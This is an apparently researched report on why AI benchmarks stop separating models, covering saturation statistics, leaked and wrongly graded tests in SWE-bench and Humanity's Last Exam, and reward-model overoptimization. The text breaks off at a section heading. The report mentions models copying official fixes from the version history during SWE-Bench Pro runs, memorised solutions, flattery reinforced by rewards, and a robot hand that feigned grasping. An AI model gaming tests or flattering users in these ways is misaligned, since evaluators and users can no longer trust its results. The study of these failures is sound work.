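| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
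| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The leading models on MATH-500 and LiveBench are tied under both settings. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, counts as highly saturated under the study's setting, although on the full count the gap between its first and fifth models is nearly three standard errors. An evaluator who retired every benchmark with an index above 0.9 would retire MATH-500 under one setting but keep it under the other. A sounder rule would require the top models to be tied under more than one reasonable estimate of noise. It would also take into account how close they are to the ceiling and whether the tie persists after the next round of model releases.

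LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leading models scored about 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnant. The index also cannot distinguish scores that have stalled below the ceiling from scores that have reached it, because the formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling. The leading model therefore always counts as being at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 20%.

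### Models answer the same questions

The formula also treats the two scores as independent, as if the models had answered different questions. In the invented example, 95% and 93% mean 475 and 465 correct answers. Suppose the leading model correctly answers ten questions that the fifth model misses, and the fifth model correctly answers none that the leader misses. Chance would produce a ten-to-nil split about once in 500 times, so the leader is almost certainly better. If the leader instead wins on 33 questions and loses on 23, the scores are the same, but luck could easily explain the difference. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only if they have each model's answers, which many leaderboards do not publish.

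In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question and found a rule of thumb to use when only total scores are available. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about √(s(1 − s) / n), which is smaller than the independent formula gives. In the invented example, with s at 94%, the standard error is 1.06 points. R rises to 1.88, just short of significance, and the index falls to 0.03, compared with the 0.92 and 0.17 calculated earlier from the same two scores.

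Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes dividing the number of questions in a benchmark by the number it would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. A result below 1 means the benchmark is too small for the comparison. By that standard, the invented benchmark would need about 1,100 questions, more than twice as many as it has.

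Even a large benchmark can fail to separate the top models. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that it was too small to distinguish the models in four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. The number of indistinguishable pairs rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

Comparing the best model with the fifth best also introduces selection bias, because the evaluator picks the two models after seeing the scores. If five models were equally good, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest scores about 1.6 standard errors apart, and the gap would exceed 1.96 standard errors more than a quarter of the time. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, use a test that corrects for this and report tiers instead of ranks. They go down the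 leaderboard and start a new tier only when a model is significantly worse than the top model in the current tier. If the top ten models form a single tier, the benchmark no longer separates them.

### What the 60 benchmarks showed

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. All were text-based, and most came from the reports that major developers publish with their models. The formula does not distinguish a saturated benchmark from a stagnant one, so some of the 29 may separate models again.

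Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. The share with a high index was 42.9% for those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% for those more than 60 months old. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this difference as only suggestive because it is not statistically significant. But when the researchers analysed all the factors together, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. The true effect could also be larger, since the study left out benchmarks without up-to-date leaderboards, which may include old ones that evaluators stopped running once they saturated.

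Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of this result comes from the formula. If the invented benchmark had 50,000 questions instead of 500 and the scores stayed at 95% and 93%, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.45. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but the correlation does not show that they stay difficult for longer.

Many developers keep their test questions private to stop models from learning them. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this delays saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and no statistical test could detect that difference. The study therefore does not show how much secrecy helps. Its conclusion that secrecy alone is not enough is still plausible, because models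 can master a skill without seeing the test. Private questions also protect against leaks, which are a different problem.

Several other supposed safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, in a comparison of about 30 of each. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to hold up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, although age may explain part of this difference too.

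### The clinical test on the same leaderboard

CMS considers a measure topped out if the gap between the 75th and 90th percentiles is at most two standard errors and the truncated coefficient of variation (TCV) is at most 0.10. Applying this test to the invented benchmark requires a full leaderboard, so suppose the benchmark has scores for 20 models. The top five score 95, 94.5, 94, 93.5 and 93. The other 15 are older or smaller models that score 91, 89, 87, then 84 down to 54 in steps of three, and finally 50.

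| | All 20 models | Top ten | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 91.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 |
| 90th percentile | 94.1 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Gap | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Twice the standard error | 6.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| TCV | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Topped out? | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are being compared. This benchmark is topped out if the evaluator counts only the top five models, but not if the evaluator counts every model, because the scores then vary too much. CMS includes all facilities with enough patients because it wants to find poor care as well as reward good care. An AI company choosing between the newest models needs to compare only the highest scorers, so the benchmark is nearly useless to it. A phone maker choosing between small, cheap models may be comparing scores of 66% and 78%, and the same benchmark would be useful to it.

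The top-ten column shows that the clinical formula should not be copied unchanged. The formula classifies ten models as topped out although their scores range from 81% to 95%, a gap of about seven standard errors on 500 questions. It doesn't take the number of questions into account. Its standard error depends on how much the models differ from one another, so adding a few very weak models to the leaderboard makes the strong ones more likely to count as tied under the percentile condition. The saturation index does account for the number of questions, but it leaves out every model below fifth place.

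### Mastery, noise or flawed questions

When the best models all score close to 100% on a valid benchmark, they may have learned what it tests, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this kind of saturation as genuine progress. The benchmark can't rank those models, but its result is still true and worth knowing. A tie caused by measurement problems is more troubling, because the models may differ in ways that matter to users.

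Evaluators can often find out why a benchmark no longer separates models by looking at the questions that the leading models miss. If a model misses different questions each time it takes the test, much of the variation is noise, and averaging several runs will reduce it. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems. For a model that solves about half of them, the smallest difference that evaluators can detect is about 11 points if they ignore the fact that the models answered the same questions. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to eight points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between two and four. These methods take much less work than writing a new benchmark.

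If each model reliably misses different questions, real differences between models may not show in their total scores. Dong and colleagues found this pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, where the top ten agents each solved 76–80% of the tasks but together solved 91%. Some of that gap is probably luck, but it shows that the tasks can still reveal differences between agents.

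When all the leading models miss the same questions, the questions may be at fault. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, which caps legitimate scores below 100%. Leading models seem to have reached such a cap on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. labindex, a site that tracks AI models, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, which would put the highest legitimate score at around 95%. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the top three models on September 1, 2026 scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a gap of about one and a half questions between first and third. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, removed it from its main index on September 4, calling it exceptional but now saturated.

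GPQA Diamond also shows that an incorrect question count can change the result of a significance test. An example table in the paper by Akhtar and colleagues gives the benchmark 564 questions instead of 198. In a separate table, the best model scores 87.7% and the fifth-best scores 82.9%. If the test uses the full question count, that gap is statistically significant with 564 questions but not with 198.

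### Ties caused by pass/fail scoring

Dong and colleagues argue that changing how a saturated benchmark is scored is sometimes enough, without the usual step of writing harder tasks. They re-scored published runs of eight benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. One was ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose solutions can always be improved. Its official score, based on contest performance, separates the top ten models into three tiers. When the researchers instead passed each run that at least matched the median human contestant and failed the rest, all ten models fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and pass/fail scoring gave them no credit for how much they beat it by.

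Raising the pass mark did not solve the problem. With the contest winner as the standard, the newer models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. Each pass mark separates models only within a narrow range of ability. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend graded credit on a logarithmic scale, with 0 for a baseline solution, 1 for a strong human or expert reference, and a maximum of 3. If the reference program runs twice as fast as the baseline, one that runs four times as fast scores 2 and one that runs eight times as fast scores 3. On this scale, the top ten on ALE-Bench again form three tiers.

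Graded scoring does not always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the best models, and the graded score blurred the differences because a few tasks produced extreme results. Graded scoring also requires a quantity to grade, and Dong and colleagues found one in only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. In one of these 18, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time, checks it against a limit and discards the number.

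### Why the usual recipe for reasoning benchmarks ran out

For several years, developers of reasoning benchmarks took much the same approach. They used text-only questions with easily graded answers, which human experts could solve within several hours and do better on than models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that this approach is now obsolete in science, mathematics and programming. Models have become so good at short, written problems with checkable answers that it is hard to find any that experts can solve and models can't.

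GPQA shows how much effort the older method of building benchmarks took near the end of its use. Experts reviewed one another's questions and tried those from other fields, to check that a physicist, for example, could not easily answer the chemistry questions. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker estimates that GPQA lasted about two years, from late 2023 to the winter of 2025, and considers that impressive.

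Epoch AI's proposal is to give up at least one part of the recipe:

- Text only. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in under half an hour.
- Short tasks. A benchmark could require a model to improve over a long series of card games, or to write a C compiler as efficient as those in common use.
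- Easy grading. Evaluators could use existing systems for judging human work, as they did when official judges marked AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI suggests law reviews, conference awards and short-story contests.
- Tasks that experts can do. Unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check have no human ceiling, and neither do problems that ask for the fastest possible program.

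Some of this room is already disappearing. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long inputs, when no earlier model had reached 40%. By July 2026, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics without human help, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

A benchmark with no maximum score can also fail to separate models. One of Epoch AI's examples of an open-ended benchmark is AlgoTune, which asks models to speed up numerical programs. Dong and colleagues found that AlgoTune's official score divided its top ten into only two tiers, although about 70% of runs beat the reference they used.

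Harder tasks also tend to be fewer, because they cost more to write, run and grade. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 40 physics problems among the tests in version 5.0 of its index. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models that each solve about half of 66 tasks in a single run would have to differ by about 12 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Artificial Analysis runs each of those tasks three times, which reduces the noise from a model's varying answers but not the noise from having only 66 tasks. A new benchmark can therefore fail to separate the best models from the start, even when all of them are far from solving it.

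## How can evaluators tell that a benchmark has leaked or is wrongly graded?

A leaked benchmark inflates scores because models can recall answers they could not have worked out. Grading errors can distort scores in either direction, since a bad test may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks, is the best-documented example of all these faults. OpenAI helped create the second version in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI then recommended a successor, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

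### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the public history of open-source software. When someone reports a fault in a program, a developer typically submits a change to the code, called a patch, together with tests that check it. The original benchmark, released in 2023, contains 2,294 of these reports from 12 Python projects. For each task, a model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch.

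OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each patch is graded on two sets of tests that the model can't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on the developer's patch, so they should show whether the model has fixed the fault. Tests in the second set pass before and after the developer's fix, so they show whether the model has broken anything else. A patch earns credit only if it passes every test in both sets.

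The developers wrote these tests to check their own patches, so some of them are unfair when used to grade anyone else's. In one task, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The developers later decided to show a warning to anyone who used the setting, and their test requires the exact wording of that warning. A model that has read only the user's report has almost no chance of matching it.

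In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team asked 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers rated each task, and a task was dropped if any of them found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI selected 500 of the rest and released them as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible ones.

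The reviewers mainly looked for reasons a correct patch might fail. They could mention in a comment that a test was easy to cheat, but they did not rate whether the tests would catch a wrong patch. OpenAI also warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

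About 49 of those tasks had tests that were too narrow because they required details the description left open. For example, one task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the type of each variable. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their own patch. If a model solves the problem but gives its function a different name, the tests crash before they check anything.

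Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, checking for work the task description never requested. One such task comes from sympy, a mathematics library whose developers fixed three faults in a single patch. The task description covers only one of the faults, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other 418 are sound, and no model can legitimately pass a flawed one, the highest legitimate score is 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was 2.7 points below that, so the benchmark seemed to have almost no room left for measurable improvement.

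But a score below the ceiling can still include points from flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If the record holder did the same, it solved about 89% of the sound tasks, rather than the 97% its total suggests. The plateau may therefore have hidden real differences in ability as well as bad tests.

The audit's error rate is well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. In a small check, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers, who decide which patches a project accepts, to review 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task. This seems to conflict with the audit, but OpenAI would count a task with an unfair test as flawed even if every patch submitted for it was bad, and METR would not.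 The number of flawed tasks is therefore an upper limit on how many points a model loses to them.

### How the audit found memorised solutions

OpenAI first suspected a leak when it read GPT-5.2's reasoning on a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, and included it in its patch.

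To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, official patch and tests, and GPT-5 had 15 turns to get details out of the other model, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples the company published.

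All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the task's description and official patch, including the line numbers. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. This is convincing evidence that the models had been trained on some of the solutions, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score.

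The models may have learned the answers from sources other than the benchmark itself. Every later version of Django contains the fixes that its SWE-bench tasks require, so a model trained on current code has already seen many of the solutions. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not solve this problem.

### Tasks that models pass wrongly

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it could not find tests that let bad patches through. A model that passes such a test every time appears to have no trouble with the task. The pneumonia measure likewise missed patients who got antibiotics needlessly.

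Other researchers had been finding lenient tests for more than a year. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 passing patches from the original benchmark and traced the suspicious ones to leaked solutions and weak tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to Verified and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 patches that had wrongly passed, and correcting their grades changed about a quarter of the leaderboard positions.

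The largest study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), collected 11,041 patches that the top 30 agents had written and that had passed on Verified. The researchers then strengthened the tests. First they added tests for lines of code that the official patch affects but the old tests never ran. Then they asked a language model to write subtly wrong patches that passed all the tests, and added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

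Stronger tests can introduce the opposite error by rejecting correct patches. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks wrongly demanded details of the official patch. They corrected these, and even with all 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still rejected 15.2% of the patches. Some of those rejections are debatable. In one task, Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official patch converts the password to text, but 25 of the agents' patches do not, so they fail if someone has stored it as a number. Yu and colleagues count those patches as wrong, but OpenAI's auditors might have called the new test too wide, because the task doesn't mention numeric passwords.

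Maintainers are stricter still. In METR's main study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Many rejections were for poor style, which SWE-bench doesn't try to measure, so this result is stronger evidence that a passing patch may not be usable than that the benchmark grades wrongly.

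### SWE-bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 1,865 tasks, whose official patches average 107 lines across four files. Writers added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests expect. These additions should have prevented failures like the one in pylint.

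Pro also has three defences against leaks. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to deter AI companies from training on the code. Another 858 tasks are secret, and 276 come from the private code of startups. When OpenAI used its questioning method on Pro, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

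The new benchmark, Pro, was much harder for the models, but its tests were no better at rejecting wrong patches. Eight days after OpenAI's recommendation, Yu and colleagues reported that strengthening the tests on a sample of 150 Pro tasks lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

Top scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged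 task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for a single space in a piece of text, but whose hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on July 8, 2026, and named no replacement.

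The audit's figures can't be squared with the top score unless models were passing a good number of broken tasks:

| | AI agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Score for solving all the remaining tasks and no others | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Top reported score | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Points that must come from broken tasks | 7.7 | 14.4 |
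| Share of all tasks whose main fault was a lenient test | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Points left over if the model passed all of those | 3.6 | 5.0 |

At least 8 to 14 points of the record score came from tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered broken. Lenient tests can explain about half of those points by the agents' count and two thirds by the engineers'. The rest must come from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which a model would usually fail without cheating.

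Some of those passes may be fair. A model may guess an unstated requirement by studying the project's conventions, and the reviewers may have wrongly called some tasks broken. The model may also remember the official patch, despite the copyleft licences.

A model could also have looked up the answer during the test. VentureBeat reports that the software for running SWE-Bench Pro gave models the project's full version history, including the official fix. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, found that Claude models had used it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes the same weakness and how to fix it by hiding the history and blocking access to GitHub, the site that hosts most of the projects. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's retraction, because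 some models were copying fixes.

Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by publishing which broken tasks each model passed and then rerunning those tasks with the history hidden. If the models then failed, they had been copying from the history. If they still passed, evaluators could check their patches for arbitrary details that the models could only have memorised.

OpenAI's count of broken tasks is probably too low. Nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The filter also relied partly on records of models' failures, so it was more likely to miss tests that were too lenient.

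### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Errors are also common in benchmarks that experts write from scratch. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduces Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered prizes for questions and accepted only those that leading models got wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers.

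Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a test hard, but it also concentrates errors. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong answers in the key. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps only 190 of them. It keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers a bad question correctly is marked wrong. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and human reviewers have to find them.

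Reviewers missed many wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Errors remained a year later, after a public review. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depends on the assumed maximum number of load cycles, and engineers commonly use either one million or ten million.

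Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check and repair the whole exam. They found 668 questions sound as published, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so these counts don't show that three quarters of the exam was faulty.

The test results give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on questions with revised wording or answers, and 10 points across all the text-only questions. If the unrevised questions contributed nothing to the gain, about 26% of the text-only questions had a change that affected scoring. The same calculation gives 24–29% for the other six models. Some of the gain could be false, because language models helped flag questions and suggest repairs, so a mistake that many models share might have entered the new answer key. Experts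 made the final decisions, which reduces that risk but does not remove it.

The corrections raised every model's score by roughly 8 to 12 points but did not change the order of the seven models, apart from breaking one tie. The original scores were therefore good enough for choosing between the models, but GPT-5.2's score of 33% seriously understated the share of such questions it could answer.

### What each method can miss

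Expert re-grading is the most direct way to find errors, but the results depend on which items the experts examine. OpenAI's February audit covered only failures, so it would miss incorrect answers that were marked as passes. Yu and colleagues checked only passes, which leaves out correct answers that were marked as failures. To estimate the error rate of a whole benchmark, auditors need to check both passes and failures on a random sample of items. If 15 of 100 sampled items were flawed, the estimated range for the true rate would be about 9% to 23%.

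Experts also make mistakes and disagree. To check the maintainers who were reviewing AI-written patches, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written ones. METR adjusted its results for this. Otherwise, it would have blamed the models for some of the reviewers' inconsistency.

Comparing a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new or reworded ones can reveal a leak. If a model scores 80% on the published questions and 65% on new ones written to the same specification, it may have memorised answers, or the new questions may be harder. Testing an older model, trained before the original questions were published, helps distinguish these explanations. If the older model scores 50% on both sets, the sets are probably equally hard, and the newer model's 15-point gap is likely due to memorisation.

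Without such a check, a gap between public and private scores is hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored 41.8% on Pro's public tasks and 15.7% on the tasks from startups' private code. That could indicate a leak, but commercial code may also be harder to work with. Rewording the questions can miss a leak, because a model that has memorised how developers fixed a bug can apply the fix however the question describes it.

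A third approach is to use questions that did not exist when the developer trained the model. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese professional exams in finance and can add new ones after each sitting. Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark contains 113 programming tasks written from scratch, whose solutions have never been added to the original projects, according to Epoch AI. New questions protect against leaks only until the next generation of models trains on them. Each new batch can also bring new errors. In early versions of *JFinBench*, the software that extracted questions from exam papers confused lists of conditions with answer options, and human checkers had to correct the mistakes.

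Benchmark developers can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every test file so that AI companies can find and remove those files from their training data. If a finished model can complete the string, it has almost certainly seen a marked file. But the string disappears when someone copies a question into a forum post or translates it, and it offers no protection when the answers are already public elsewhere, as they are for SWE-bench. It also keeps test files out of training data only if companies filter for it.

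Memory probes like OpenAI's can prove that a model has seen particular answers, but not that it hasn't. A model may have learned enough from a solution to reproduce the idea without being able to recite the text, and better prompts might draw out text that a probe missed. A less direct probe gives a model a description of a bug, but not the code, and asks which file needs changing. theorydelta, an online guide for developers, cites a study in which models were six times better at this on SWE-bench Verified than on other Python projects. Familiarity with famous projects could account for some of that difference, since a programmer who has used Django for years might also name the right file from memory.

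## When has a reward model or reward specification stopped tracking its goal?

A faulty reward changes the model trained on it, whereas a leaked or wrongly graded benchmark only misleads the people who read its scores. If a developer trains a model on a faulty reward for a month and then discards the reward, the model keeps the behaviors it learned. Similarly, VA hospitals once had bonuses for giving pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours, and they continued the practice after the bonuses ended.

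### How a reward changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, with a set of reward signals that rate the model's answers on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

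Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is good, and the model writes four answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Many training algorithms compare each score with the average, here 0.5, so a training step on these answers makes the last one more likely and the first two less likely. If the last answer scored 0.9 because it flattered the user, the model becomes slightly more likely to flatter the next user, and training repeats this step over a huge number of answers.

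Where no automatic test can check an answer, a reward model often supplies the rating. Its developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Reward models usually learn from human choices between answers written before the language model's training against the reward model began. As training changes the language model, it starts to write kinds of answers that nobody has compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

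Developers can also use a reward model without training on it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the language model, so switching off the reward model ends its influence, whereas the changes made by reinforcement learning remain after the reward model is switched off.

### Overoptimization curves

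In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. They needed a true reward to compare with the proxy, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

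They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. If the starting model gave a certain answer 1% of the time and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed two curves:

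- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Meanwhile, the proxy's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence there is d² = 6.25, and the true reward is 1.25. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt.

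| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the true reward peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, where the KL divergence is about 20 and the true reward is 1.79. For any α and β, doubling d from its peak value loses 39% of the gain under reinforcement learning and all of it under best-of-n.

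Reinforcement learning is the greater danger in practice. In the example, best-of-n would have to sample about 200 billion answers per prompt to lose its whole gain. Reinforcement learning can keep optimizing because each update starts from the model the previous update produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Optimizing a larger language model against the same proxy did not make the gold score peak earlier.

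Later studies mostly support the general shape of the curve. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits those methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. The problem therefore doesn't come only from a language model exploiting a separate reward model.

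The 2022 study left open how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a rule for this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization doesn't help and may do harm.

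Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million would therefore only about double the divergence that a developer should allow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the gain by about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well as one in √ln M, so the exact form is less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues also used no human judgements, and they reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a model.

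The lack of human judgements matters because developers have no gold score outside such experiments. They can ask people to rate answers, but measuring a small change takes many ratings, and the peak moves whenever the data, the reward model or the training method changes. People can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues recall a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not have revealed the problem, because they would have made the same mistake again.

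### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

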